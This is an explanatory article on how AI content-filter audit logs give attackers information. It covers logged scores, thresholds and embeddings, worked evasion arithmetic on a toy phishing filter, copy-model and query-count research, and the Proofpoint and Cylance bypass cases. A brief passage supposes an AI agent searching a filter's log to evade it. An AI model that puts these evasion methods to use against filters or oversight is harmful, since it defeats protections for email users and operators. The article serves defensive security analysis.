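# Audit logs as an attack surface: what recorded thresholds, embeddings and prompts give an attacker

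## What AI audit logs record and who can read them

An audit log is a lasting record of a system's events and decisions that an organisation keeps so it can check them later. A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can get information from it or put input into it. An audit log is normally one of a system's defences, but it also becomes part of the attack surface when an attacker can read it and its entries would help them. AI systems that screen their inputs or outputs tend to write such entries.

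A person types a prompt, the text that a language model is to answer. The operator, the company that runs the service, has usually placed a system prompt in front of it, with standing instructions such as "answer only questions about our products". A filter, which is a classifier or rule that decides whether to allow or block an item, typically checks the prompt before the model answers, and a second filter may check the answer. Many filters first give the item a number, the score, and change their decision at a fixed value, the threshold. The margin is the distance between the score and the threshold. Some filters also turn the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text, image or face so that similar items get similar lists. The filter can then measure how close a new prompt is to prompts that the operator already considers harmful.

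### Why operators keep these records

Scarfone and Souppaya (2023), in *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide*, define a log as a record of events in an organisation's computing assets, made up of entries that each describe one event. The uses listed in the guide, which comes from the US standards agency NIST, apply readily to an AI filter. If a customer complains about a blocked request, the operator can look up what happened and account for it. If the filter starts blocking recipes after an update, an engineer can trace the fault to that update. An account that sends forty near-identical prompts, each scoring slightly lower than the last, stands out only if the operator recorded the scores. After a break-in, investigators use the entries to work out who did what and when. Some operators must also keep such records by law.

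The guide covers logs in general and includes a question for reviewers about whether it should address generative AI at all. NIST lists it as a draft and the 2006 edition as the final version.

The call for audit logs designed for machine learning predates today's chatbots. In *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Papernot (2018) examined how each of Saltzer and Schroeder's classic design principles for secure computer systems applies to learned models. One of them, compromise recording, holds that a reliable record of break-ins can sometimes replace elaborate prevention. Papernot expected auditing to matter because many machine learning services, like search engines and spam filters, hardly check who is sending them queries. He wanted better records and a program that analyses them for violations of a security policy. For example, an operator could log every query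 that matches the training data exactly or almost exactly. A burst of such queries would suggest that someone is trying to find out whose data the model learned from. He called the design of such auditing systems largely an open problem.

He also wrote that the logs "will be targeted by adversaries". He concluded that they must be tamperproof and left that problem to ordinary computer security, but he did not discuss an adversary who reads the log without altering it. In the same talk, he noted that if a system withholds its low-confidence predictions, an attacker will probably adapt to the specific confidence threshold, so the threshold is useful to an attacker who can read the log. But he also held that secrecy about a model protects it only a little, since an insider can leak it and an outsider can often build a usable imitation from its answers. An operator therefore should not rely on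 hiding the log as the only protection.

In a later blog post, *AI Audit Trails Are an Attack Surface*, the security vendor Syntex prints an example record with a confidence of 0.73, the weights of four features and a model version. Syntex claims that a thousand such records amount to a complete map of what the product detects. The post states this position clearly but gives no evidence for it, such as an experiment or a named victim, and Syntex sells the kind of log protection it recommends.

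### A sample entry

The following entry is invented. A company runs a writing assistant with a filter against phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords.

```
time            2026-03-02T10:14:07Z
request_id      r-58213
account_id      a-1907
prompt          "Write an urgent email from our bank asking
                 Maria Lopez to confirm her password.
                 It is for staff training."
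embedding       [0.12, -0.48, 0.31, ...]
score           0.79
threshold       0.70
contributions   similarity to known phishing   0.45
                asks for a password            0.18
                urgent wording                 0.16
model_version   phish-filter-3.2
action          BLOCK
```

The time, request ID and account ID identify the event. An investigator can use the request ID to link this entry to records of the same request from other parts of the system. The entry contains the full prompt, including a colleague's name. The embedding would be far longer in practice. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a shared vocabulary of field names for monitoring AI systems, gives 512 and 1,024 numbers as example lengths.

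The filter blocked the request because its score of 0.79 was above the threshold of 0.70. An auditor can see from the margin of 0.09 that the decision was fairly close, and may well conclude from the last sentence of the prompt that the filter was wrong. The score is the sum of three contributions (0.45 + 0.18 + 0.16 = 0.79), the largest of which comes from comparing the embedding with those of known phishing messages. In more complicated models the score is not a simple sum, so engineers estimate the contributions afterwards with methods such as LIME and SHAP. The model version identifies the filter that produced these numbers, since a score of 0.79 from the next version may mean something else.

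The person who typed the prompt saw only a refusal. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit model explanations, has a notation for the difference between what that person saw and what the log recorded. A service returns a prediction o(x) for an item x, which may be a bare label or a set of confidence values. An explanation mechanism adds a second output, e(x) = φ(f_D, x; R), where f_D is the model trained on data D and R is any extra resources, such as a reference dataset. Here the user got the bare label, while the log also holds the score and the explanation. An attacker who sees only whether each item was allowed or blocked has yes/no access, and one who sees the score has scored access.

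Every part of the entry has a counterpart in commercial or published formats, though a single record rarely contains them all. The closest match is an example record in Arize's *GUARDRAIL Spans* (2026), a reference page for the monitoring tool Phoenix. The record contains a user's message about building a bomb, a score of 0.95, a threshold of 0.7 and the result BLOCKED, though the score and threshold fields are optional. A second example on the page records a check for personal data. It includes both the original message, with a full social security number, and a copy with the number masked.

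Other formats split the information differently. Amazon Bedrock is the service through which customers of the cloud provider AWS call language models. According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, its logs record the time, account, request ID, model, caller's identity, and the full input and output up to 100 kilobytes, with anything larger in a separate file. The operator can choose to record embeddings too. This logging is off by default, and the published format has no dedicated fields for a filter's score or threshold. However, an application can log these separately for the Amazon filter that checks whether an answer is relevant and keeps to its source material. According to AWS's *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter*, every result from this filter includes the score, the threshold and the action, so an application that logs the result logs all three.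 A low score means the answer did poorly on the check. Microsoft's tracing library for such filters takes roughly the opposite approach to Bedrock's invocation logs. It has fields for a risk category, a risk score and the decision, and stores the text only if the developer opts in.

The list of contributions is the least documented part of the sample. Among these formats, only the Syntex example has an equivalent, and that example is a vendor's illustration.

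### From the application to the backup

The application first writes the entry to a file or to memory on the machine where it runs. The machine's administrators can read it there, and so can the application's developers if they have access. Syntex claims that decision logs are sometimes stored unencrypted in files that every account on the machine can open.

Next, the entry goes to a collector, a program that gathers entries from many applications and forwards them. Whoever runs the collector can read entries as they pass through and can add destinations. Bedrock does this job itself and stores entries in CloudWatch Logs, S3 or both, inside the customer's own AWS account.

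Logs are easy to read in the central store because it is built for searching. AWS publishes a sample query, only a few lines long, that ranks every caller by the amount of text they sent. On-call engineers, security analysts, perhaps support staff, and anyone else with an account on the store can read the logs. If the operator fails to protect the store, anyone on the internet can read them too, as happened to the company in Cybernews' *Millions could be exposed as AI chatbots spill data*.

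Many organisations send their logs to a specialist firm. Panther's *Amazon Bedrock Model Invocation* explains how to connect Bedrock logs to Panther's security monitoring product, and a tutorial from Arize has developers send every decision a filter makes to Arize's platform. Vendor staff who are allowed to see customer data can then read the logs, and so could anyone who breaks into the vendor's systems.

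Finally, log entries can be copied to other places. Bedrock's files in S3 can feed search engines and other databases, and CloudWatch can stream entries onward in real time. A nightly backup and a spreadsheet that an analyst exported for a quarterly report also hold the entry, and the central store's access rules cover neither of them. Scarfone and Souppaya count disposal as the last stage in managing a log, but deleting the entry from the central store doesn't remove it from the backup or the spreadsheet.

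### Five log readers

A log reader is any person or program that can read the log, with or without permission. Log readers fall into five groups: outsiders, customers (including resellers), employees, intruders and AI agents. The groups differ in how they got access and how much they can see.

An outsider may not need access to the log, because some products send their scores out. The spam filter SpamAssassin writes its verdict into the email's header. Apache SpamAssassin's *What does X-Spam-Status mean ?* gives an example with a score of 21.6, a required score of 4.0 and the names of the tests that contributed. Anyone who receives the message can see this by displaying the full headers, and the project publishes the rules and their scores. The recipient effectively gets the score, threshold and contributions lines of the sample entry, for one message at a time.

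A customer can usually read the records of its own traffic, which for Amazon's filter include the threshold. Some customers are resellers, who buy access to a model and sell it on, and they may see other people's traffic too. According to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*, researchers at the security firm Dragos found resellers who could view and keep customers' prompts using standard logging functions, without breaking in.

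An employee with search rights on the central store can often see every account's entries, so they can learn more than most customers. Because employees read logs as part of their work, their misuse of the logs is also harder to distinguish from normal use.

Intruders are known to read logs after breaking in. MITRE, a US non-profit, describes the practice in *Log Enumeration* (2023), an entry in ATT&CK, its public catalogue of techniques that attackers have used. MITRE files the technique under discovery, the stage at which an intruder is still learning about the network. Logs help with this because they show who signs in, what software runs and which other machines exist. The group Volt Typhoon searched Windows logs for successful logons, and Ember Bear went through Windows security and system logs. APT5 used a special tool to extract information from the logs of Pulse Secure's remote-access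 product. Aquatic Panda read authentication logs on Linux machines before deleting selected entries, the kind of tampering that Papernot had in mind. MITRE adds that intruders may target the central log store directly, or export logs in bulk to study on their own machines.

All the named groups read ordinary system logs, and MITRE gives no case of an intruder reading an AI filter's scores. Its catalogue does list Pacu, a tool that can collect logs from CloudWatch, one of the two places where Bedrock puts prompts. The entry is good evidence that intruders read logs when they find them, but it doesn't show what they could do with an AI filter's log.

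The newest log reader is the AI agent, a language model that can call tools on its own. Arize offers a command-line tool that fetches logged records for coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor. A developer may connect one to get help with a bug. The agent can then read whatever the developer's credentials allow, including thousands of entries that no employee would have the patience to read. Syntex claims that a language model could turn a few hundred entries into a plan for evading the filter within minutes, but does not test this.

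### Old entries and live probing

How much a log reader can learn also depends on whether they can send inputs to the system. Someone who has only last month's export is limited to prompts that other people typed, which may include nothing similar to the prompt that interests them. The export also becomes outdated if the operator changes the threshold or replaces the filter.

A reader who can both use the product and watch the log is in a much stronger position. They can send a prompt, look up its score, change one thing and send it again. The product still returns only a refusal, but the log gives them scored access instead of yes/no access. An AI agent would be in the same position if its own requests passed through a filter whose log it could search. MITRE reports a related use of live logs, in which intruders follow the defenders' response to the break-in, rather than a filter's scores,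 and adjust to it. A version of the entry from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense traces this to a 2023 report by the security firm Permiso on a group known as GUI-Vil.

In the stronger position, the attacker risks detection, because each probe creates a log entry under their account that an analyst might notice. However, Papernot warned that nobody yet knew how to tell reconnaissance from legitimate queries. Someone who studies an exported copy offline adds nothing to the log.

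## How recorded scores and thresholds make a filter easier to evade

The phishing filter behind the sample entry is simple enough to attack on paper. Suppose it computes its score as

```
s = 0.5a + 0.3b + 0.2c
```

where a is the message's similarity to known phishing, b is how directly it asks for a password and c is how urgent it sounds, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The filter blocks any message that scores above 0.70. The request in the sample entry had the values (0.9, 0.6, 0.8), hence its score of 0.79. An attacker who wants a similar message to pass has to bring that score down by the margin of 0.09. The effort this takes depends on what they can read.

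### If the log contains the weights

An attacker who knows the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 can calculate how far each feature must drop without sending a single message. Changing similarity alone requires a drop of 0.09 / 0.5 = 0.18, from 0.9 to 0.72. Changing the password request alone requires a drop of 0.30, and changing the urgency alone requires 0.45. Similarity therefore needs the smallest change of any single feature. Spreading the change over all three features in proportion to their weights makes the total change smaller still, measured as straight-line distance. The drops are then about 0.118, 0.071 and 0.047, for a distance of 0.146.

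The sample entry lists contributions instead of weights, but this makes little difference to an attacker. If the log also holds the feature values, the attacker can divide a contribution by its feature value to get the weight, which for similarity is 0.45 / 0.9 = 0.5. Without the feature values, the attacker can still see that the margin is a fifth of the largest contribution and half of the second largest.

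An attacker who knows that similarity must fall by 0.18 still has to find wording that achieves it. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes direct queries, where the attacker sets the feature values, from indirect ones, where the attacker supplies raw input and the system computes the features. Someone writing an email can control the features only indirectly, through the text. The email must also still work as phishing. A message that no longer asks for the password would pass the filter but be useless to the attacker.

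### Four queries or thirty

Now suppose that the log holds scores but no weights, and that the attacker can send messages and look up the results. This is scored access. Four queries are enough:

| Query | a | b | c | Score | Drop in score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.79 | | |
| Lower a by 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Lower b by 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
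| Lower c by 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.2 |

The four unknowns are the three weights and a constant that the filter might add to every score (zero here). Recovering a filter of this kind with d features takes d + 1 queries.

Tramèr and colleagues applied the same counting argument to logistic regression, a model whose confidence value is p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + β)), where x is the list of d features, w the list of weights and β a constant. Since ln(p/(1 − p)) equals w·x + β, each answer gives one linear equation in w and β, and d + 1 answers are usually enough to solve for both. They tested this on Amazon's machine learning service, against models they had trained themselves to stand in for a victim's. Copying one model took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and copying another took 1,485 queries and 149 seconds. Both copies agreed with the originals on every input tested.

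Rounding the logged scores slows this down a little. If the log keeps two decimals, each score may be off by 0.005, so after a step of 0.1 the weight of similarity could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. A step of 0.5 reduces the possible error from 0.1 to 0.02.

With yes/no access, the attacker can still find the similarity at which the decision flips. They start from the blocked message and lower its similarity to 0, which the filter allows, so the flip point lies between 0 and 0.9. They try the midpoint, 0.45, which passes, then 0.675, which also passes, then 0.7875, which the filter blocks. Each query halves the interval, and after ten halvings it is less than 0.001 wide and contains the flip point, 0.72.

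The same search on the other two features, each time starting from the original message, finds flips at b = 0.30 and c = 0.35. The distances moved for a, b and c are 0.18, 0.30 and 0.45. Each distance equals the margin divided by the feature's weight, so the reciprocals of the distances give weights in the ratio 5 : 3 : 2. About thirty queries have recovered these proportions. They can't determine the scale, because a filter that computes 5a + 3b + 2c and blocks above 7 would have made the same decision on every query, but an attacker doesn't need the scale to evade the filter.

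The attacker could have stopped after the first ten halvings, because by then they had feature values that pass. The other twenty showed them that similarity is the easiest feature to change. Scores thus save the attacker work, but the attacker could have finished the search without them. The saving is modest for three features and a linear formula. In a neural network, the effect of each feature changes from one input to the next, so the attacker has to keep repeating the measurement, and without scores each repetition takes extra work.

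### Deleting only the threshold

Deleting the threshold field from the log protects little if the score and the action remain. Someone who reads the log can sort the entries by score and find the highest score that the filter allowed and the lowest that it blocked. If these are 0.699 and 0.701, the threshold lies between them.

This bracket tends to narrow as the number of entries grows. Suppose N scores fall uniformly at random between 0 and 1. They divide the range into N + 1 gaps with an average width of 1/(N + 1). The gap around the threshold is about twice as wide on average, because a fixed point is more likely to fall in a wide gap than in a narrow one. The bracket's expected width is therefore about 2/(N + 1), or 0.02 for 100 entries and 0.002 for 1,000.

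Real scores are seldom so evenly spread, because many classifiers score most items near 0 or 1. If only 2% of the 1,000 entries score between 0.6 and 0.8, the expected bracket is about 0.02, ten times wider than with evenly spread scores. Rounding also limits precision. If scores are recorded to two decimals, the reader can learn only that 0.70 passed and 0.71 did not. Neither limit makes much difference to an attacker who can leave some room by aiming for 0.65. If the threshold changed halfway through the log, some allowed scores would be higher than some blocked ones, but the reader could use the timestamps and model versions to separate the two periods.

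Deleting the recorded action as well would remove the bracket around the threshold, but it would also remove what an auditor most needs to know, which is what the filter did. Storing a score band instead of the exact score loses less information.

### Training a copy model on old entries

The attacks described so far require either the weights or the ability to send messages. An attacker with old log entries needs neither. Each entry pairs an input with the filter's output, so the attacker can train a model on these pairs to imitate the filter. A model trained this way is called a copy model.

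For the toy filter, four old log entries can replace the four queries if their feature values differ enough that no entry's equation follows from the others. Tramèr and colleagues chose the inputs for their equation-solving attack at random and did not adjust them to earlier answers. Prompts that other users typed last month could also work if the log reader knows their feature values. Often the log will contain only the text, and the reader will have to guess the features or accept a rougher copy of the filter by training a model directly on the text.

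Exact scores make much better training data than decisions alone. A score of 0.79 gives an attacker one exact equation, while "blocked" shows only that the item scored above the threshold. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the confidence values, they still built copies that agreed with the original on more than 99% of possible inputs, but for some types of model this took up to 100 times as many queries.

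"Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs" also shows how confidence scores can be used to map a decision tree. A decision tree sorts each item through a series of questions until it reaches an endpoint, and the confidence score depends on the training examples that ended up there. Two items with the same long decimal have therefore probably followed the same path. By changing one feature at a time and checking for a new decimal, the researchers mapped whole trees on the machine learning service BigML, one with 1,150 queries and another with 4,013. Anyone reading a log of full-precision scores from such a model could group the entries by path.

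Once the attacker has a copy, they can test drafts against it on their own machine. OWASP's *Input threats*, a guide from a non-profit that publishes free security advice, removes three controls from its list of defences against such an attacker: rate limits, detection of suspicious series of inputs, and hiding the model's confidence. All three obstruct the search for a message that works, but the attacker now does that searching on the copy, and the operator sees only the finished message.

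It is less certain that the finished message will pass. Papernot explains that it might because different models tend to make many of the same mistakes, so an input that fools the copy often fools the original too. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) cites success rates of up to 100% in certain scenarios for attackers who prepared their inputs on several substitute models at once. However, *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) cites studies in which inputs did not always carry over, especially when the attacker wanted one particular wrong answer. An attacker doesn't face that difficulty with a two-outcome filter, because the only wrong answer for a phishing message is "allowed".

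Attackers can also get training data without a log. OWASP notes that an attacker can rehearse on a similar product from another supplier or on a model trained with data they labelled themselves. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) describes a German campaign that collected data from the public to reverse-engineer the secret credit score of the agency SCHUFA. An operator's log saves this work and supplies the target's own outputs. Researchers have used recorded scores to study two commercial filters, from Proofpoint and Cylance. For language models, OWASP adds that a collection of successful attacks and the outputs they produced helps people construct new attacks.

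### Query counts from image classifiers

The best measurements of how much scores help an attacker come from research on image classifiers between 2016 and 2019. In these experiments, the attacker slightly alters a picture that the model recognises, until the model gives a wrong answer but a person sees no important difference. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example.

Ilyas and colleagues attacked one network, trained on ImageNet photographs, at three levels of access. For each picture, they picked a wrong answer at random as the target and changed no pixel by more than 5% of its range. The last column below is simple division and assumes one query a minute, the rate in a worked example by OWASP.

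| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries | Time at one query a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for every class | 99.2% | 11,550 | 8 days |
| Top answer and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | 34 days |
| Top answer only | 90% | 2.7 million | 5 years |

Hiding all the scores multiplied the number of queries by about 234, because each score then had to be estimated with a batch of queries. With scores, the attack adds a little random noise to one copy of the picture, subtracts the same noise from another, and compares the two results. The differences over many such pairs add up to an estimate of the direction in which to change the picture. Without scores, Ilyas and colleagues estimated each one by altering the picture at random many times and counting how often the model still gave the wrong answer they wanted, which shows roughly how secure that answer is.

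Queries also cost money. At the time, the image-checking company Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500. At that price, the median attack would cost about $22 with full scores and about $6,500 without scores.

Other researchers soon found more efficient ways to use yes/no answers. The Boundary Attack by Brendel and colleagues starts from any image that the model already gets wrong, even one that looks nothing like the original. It then takes small random steps towards the original, keeping only those that leave the model still wrong. The altered images were about as close to the originals as those made by attacks with full access to the network. On one ImageNet network, the median squared difference per pixel value was 6.5 × 10⁻⁸, against 5.2 × 10⁻⁸ and 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ for two leading full-access methods.

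But the Boundary Attack wastes queries because it discards every step that fails. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses the failed steps too. It first finds the boundary by halving, as in the toy example. From there it tries many small random moves, multiplies each by +1 if the model is still wrong and −1 if it is not, and averages the results. On the toy filter, the average would approach the proportions 5 : 3 : 2. On small colour photographs, 1,000 queries were enough to bring every pixel within 8 of 255 brightness levels of the original for about 70% of the altered images. The Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries for the same result.

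The ratio of 234 applies to the attacks of 2018 and isn't a constant. It is hard to tell from these papers how much of the gap remained a year later, partly because they tested different networks. When Chen and colleagues aimed for a particular wrong answer on ImageNet, the median change after 20,000 yes/no queries was still 9.1% of a pixel's range, well above the 5% that Ilyas and colleagues had allowed. When any wrong answer would do, which is closer to the case of a filter that can only allow or block, 1,000 queries brought the median change down to 5.7%. *ADBA* (2024) reports a yes/no attack that used fewer queries than four leading methods across six ImageNet models.

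None of these counts applies directly to a phishing filter. A program can alter thousands of pixels by tiny amounts, but an email has to be changed a word at a time and remain readable. Papernot complained that researchers studying image classifiers had stopped counting the attacker's effort because images are so easy to manipulate. In other fields, such as network intrusion detection, each attempt may take more effort. Still, access to scores can't be worse for an attacker than access to yes/no answers, because the attacker can ignore the scores, and in these experiments using them saved a great deal of work.

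### Match scores in biometrics

People working on face and fingerprint recognition knew of this problem by the early 2000s. A biometric matcher compares a new sample with the one on file, calculates a match score, and accepts the person if the score is high enough. In a hill-climbing attack, the attacker submits an arbitrary face, makes a small change, and keeps the change if the score rises. After enough rounds, the matcher may accept an image that never came from the person on file.

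Scores help an attacker who is trying to impersonate someone to a biometric system more than they help the author of a phishing email. Attacks that rely only on yes/no decisions must start from an input the system already accepts, a requirement Brendel and colleagues list among their assumptions. The phisher can start from any harmless message, since the filter will pass it, but the impersonator has no accepted sample to start from. Every early attempt is rejected, and without a score the impersonator can't tell which attempts came closer. A biometric log that stores accepted samples would also help, because it would supply that starting point.

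The traditional advice is to return a coarse score or none at all. If the toy filter rounds its scores to one decimal, the baseline of 0.79 becomes 0.8. Lowering the password request by 0.1 gives 0.76, which also rounds to 0.8, so the attacker learns almost nothing from that query. But the reported score drops to 0.7 as soon as the true score falls below 0.75, and the attacker can find this edge by repeated halving, just as they would find the threshold. The distances to the edge are 0.08, 0.13 and 0.20, and their reciprocals again give the ratio 5 : 3 : 2. With rounding, the attacker again needs about thirty queries instead of four.

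Coarse scores give the attacker something like yes/no access with several thresholds instead of one. An attacker using hill climbing can measure progress by which thresholds an input has crossed, provided they are close enough together for a small change to reach the next one. If the steps are very wide, the scores help little more than a plain "reject" does.

OWASP gives much the same advice for AI systems in general. It recommends rounding confidence values, replacing them with broad ranges or leaving them out, unless users need them, as a doctor might. It also warns that the measure is fragile on its own, because attackers can approximate the missing values by submitting similar inputs and watching how the output changes. The advice covers what a model returns to its users. An operator who rounds the score on the screen but logs the exact value follows it only in part, because every log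 reader still has scored access.

### Should an operator rely on secrecy?

The nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs held that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Saltzer and Schroeder's list of design principles includes a later version of this idea, called open design. Papernot invoked that principle to argue against relying on a secret model.

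Kerckhoffs allowed a system one secret, its key, but a filter's threshold would make a very poor key. An attacker who guesses the threshold wrong learns whether to go higher or lower, while a wrong guess at a good key gives no such hint. With scores recorded to two decimals, there are about a hundred possible thresholds, so halving the range seven times is enough to find the right one. An operator can also replace a key easily without changing how well the cipher works, but moving the threshold from 0.70 to 0.65 changes what happens to every honest customer whose message scores in between.

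Tramèr and colleagues appear to take the opposite view. They write that in spam and fraud detection a model's confidentiality is critical to its usefulness, because an attacker who learns the model can often evade it. But their paper also shows how quickly paying customers can extract such models. Both sides accept that knowing the filter helps an attacker and that the operator can't count on keeping it secret. They disagree about how much a temporary advantage is worth.

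#### The price of opacity

Ghalme and colleagues show that secrecy can make the operator's own decisions less accurate. Their work is on strategic classification, which deals with people who change their behaviour to get a better decision.

Their example is a lender. Each applicant has features x, and h(x) says whether they are in truth creditworthy. The lender's rule f approves or refuses. Approval is worth +1 to an applicant and refusal −1, so an applicant will change their features if the change costs less than 2 and leads to approval. The lender knows that this will happen and sets a stricter rule to allow for it. If the rule is public, applicants respond to f. If it is secret, they respond to f̂, the version they have pieced together from other people's results. Write Δ_f̂(x) for the features that applicant x presents after responding to f̂. The lender's error is then

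```
err(f, f̂) = probability that h(x) ≠ f(Δ_f̂(x))
```

and the price of opacity is err(f, f̂) − err(f, f). A positive price means that the lender makes more mistakes by keeping the rule secret.

Suppose, for example, that each applicant has a single score, which they can raise by up to 0.20, and that the lender approves anyone at 0.70 or above. The lender chose 0.70 because the truly creditworthy applicants start at 0.50 or above and can reach it. If the threshold is public, they all do. Now suppose that it is secret and applicants believe it is 0.68. Creditworthy applicants who start below 0.68 raise their scores to exactly 0.68, and those between 0.68 and 0.70 do nothing. The lender refuses them all, so an error of 0.02 denies a loan to every creditworthy applicant who started below 0.70. If applicants had instead believed the threshold was 0.72, only those who started between 0.50 and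 0.52 would have missed out, because they would have thought it was out of reach and given up.

Ghalme and colleagues call the people whose outcome depends on secrecy the enlargement set. They prove that the lender would approve everyone in this set under a public rule but refuses them under a secret one. They also prove that secrecy raises the lender's error rate whenever the set's share of applicants is more than twice the error rate under a public rule. Some of the extra refusals correct mistakes the lender would have made under a public rule, so their share of applicants can't exceed that error rate. The other extra refusals are new mistakes, and they outnumber the corrections when the set's share is more than twice the error rate.

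In a simulation with a single feature, the loss from secrecy was about 0.5 when applicants had seen very few examples, and it levelled off at about 0.3 once they had seen around 100. In a second test, on 20,222 loan records from the lending site Prosper, secrecy reduced accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants had few examples and still by about 4 points when each had 4,096. With few examples, the secret rule refused roughly half of the creditworthy applicants whom an open rule would have approved. Applicants with few connections on the site fared worst, because they had the fewest results to learn from. These figures illustrate the theory more than they measure real behaviour, because the researchers simulated how applicants would respond and took the site's own risk ratings as the truth.

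The result depends on assumptions that fit a lender better than a phishing filter. The lender has tightened its rule expecting honest people to adapt to it, and secrecy does harm because they then adapt wrongly. Most people who send ordinary email never think about the filter. Many of those who study it are attackers, and the operator benefits when an attacker misjudges the threshold and gets blocked. Ghalme and colleagues note that secrecy can improve the decisions in some cases.

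The argument still has some force for people like the sender of the sample request, who said the email was for staff training. Honest users who have to reword legitimate requests can only guess at a secret rule, and some will give up. That is a reason to tell users what the filter blocks, but not to let them read a log of other customers' scores. The operator can publish the rule and keep the log closed.

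#### What hidden scores buy the operator

Hiding the scores does force an attacker to make more queries. In the 2018 experiment, the median rose from 11,550 to 2.7 million. The protection this gives depends on the rate limit. At one query a minute, the attack takes about five years instead of about a week. But Chen and colleagues noted in 2019 that Google's image service accepted 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, 2.7 million queries take 25 hours, so hiding the scores delays the attack by about a day.

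More queries also give the operator more chances to notice the attack. Chen and colleagues note that a system could treat many similar queries within a short time as fraud. OWASP recommends comparing each input with the user's earlier ones over a long window, so that an attacker can't hide the probes among unrelated requests. Its warning signs include dense clusters of near-identical inputs and confidence that rises steadily over a series of queries. For the toy filter, the equivalent of rising confidence would be a steadily falling phishing score.

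An attacker can evade this kind of detection by spreading the queries over many accounts, and a customer who is methodically testing a product can look just like one who is probing it. Detection would also be difficult for an attack as short as the one on the toy filter, where even the yes/no search took only about thirty messages. However, the operator has some choice in what to record for this purpose. Only the trend in confidence requires exact scores. An analyst can find clusters of similar inputs from the prompts or their embeddings alone, although recording either carries its own risks.

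## Proofpoint and Cylance: two filters studied through the scores they recorded

In 2019, two pairs of security researchers used scores recorded by commercial filters to help find ways past those filters. Will Pearce and Nick Landers studied Proofpoint's email filter, and Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini studied Cylance's antivirus program. Both pairs were testing the products and published their results.

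### Copying Proofpoint's email filter

Proofpoint Email Protection checks a company's incoming mail and, like SpamAssassin, writes several scores into each message's header. The recipient can read these scores, but the sender usually doesn't see them. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) describes how they could still reach the sender. If someone writes to an address that doesn't exist, the filter may pass the message on to the company's mail server, which sends back a delivery failure notice containing the scores. The sender can therefore see how the filter scored the message without having an account or breaking in.

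In *42*, a talk at the security conference DerbyCon on 7 September 2019, Landers and Pearce discussed how security testers can use machine learning in their work. The code they released with it, *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (2019), collects scored emails and trains a model on them to copy Proofpoint's filter.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes their attack. After noticing the scores in the headers, they sent many emails through the filter and collected the results. Each header held more than one score, and they chose to imitate "mlxlogscore" because it correlated with the scores for spam and phishing. It generally lay between 1 and 999, with higher values for safer messages.

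The copy was a neural network that treated each email as a "bag of words", considering which words appeared but not their order. Pearce and Landers searched the copy offline for words that raised or lowered the score. Words that lowered it included "software" and "unsub", presumably from "unsubscribe". They then used what they had learned to write malicious emails, and the real filter gave these emails better scores. MITRE reports that the emails bypassed the filter, but not how many the researchers sent or how many arrived.

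MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, an entry in the public list of security flaws, appeared on 30 March 2020, almost seven months after the talk. It claims less than ATLAS does. It describes emails that receive better scores "with a goal of delivering malicious emails", but doesn't mention any that got through.

The entry rates the flaw 3.7 out of 10, or Low. The rating assumes that the attack is difficult to carry out, although it requires no login and no mistake by a user. It counts only a small loss of confidential information, not the harm done if a phishing email later tricks an employee, so it is a poor measure of how useful the scores are to a phisher.

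### Proofpoint's reply

Proofpoint disputed how much the research mattered in practice. It said that "mlxlogscore" was an interim value inside its spam engine, MLX, and that the product did not use it directly to block spam. MLX also played no part in detecting viruses or malware. Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes, and the vast majority of its customers also ran a second engine, which adjusted its scoring in real time for each recipient. Customers could stop the failed-delivery notices by having the filter check that each recipient existed. They could also switch off the header, which Proofpoint said would not make the product less effective.

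An interim score can be useful to an attacker, but it is a less reliable guide than a final one. Suppose a filter gives each message one score for its wording and another for its sender, and blocks the message if the average is above 0.70. An attacker whose message scores 0.90 for wording and 0.80 for sender sees only the wording score. They improve the wording until it scores 0.65 and expect the message to pass, but the average is still 0.725 and the filter blocks it. The attacker could tell from the wording score what to change, but not by how much. The correlation that led Pearce and Landers to choose "mlxlogscore" has a similar weakness. It held for the emails they had collected, but might not hold for emails written specifically to raise that score.

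The frequent updates would probably have made the copy less accurate over time, but Proofpoint doesn't say by how much. A new rule against one spam campaign may leave the scores for most other words unchanged. The second engine looks like a bigger obstacle, because a message has to get past both engines, and scores collected through one set of addresses reveal less about a filter that treats each recipient differently. Proofpoint doesn't report testing the crafted emails against the second engine.

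If the filter works just as well without the header, it did not need to send out the scores. But according to Proofpoint, customers mostly used the header to see the scores in other systems that handled the mail afterwards, so removing it makes the filter's decisions harder for them to check. Verifying recipients avoids this problem because it only stops the scores from going back to outsiders.

### One number in Cylance's log

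Cylance, which belonged to BlackBerry, sold an antivirus program that used a neural network to decide whether a file was malicious. Ashkenazy and Zini, who run the Sydney security firm Skylight Cyber, described their attack on the program in the firm's *Cylance, I Kill You!*, which they published on 18 July 2019. Ashkenazy said in SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* that the whole project, including the blog post, had taken about a week.

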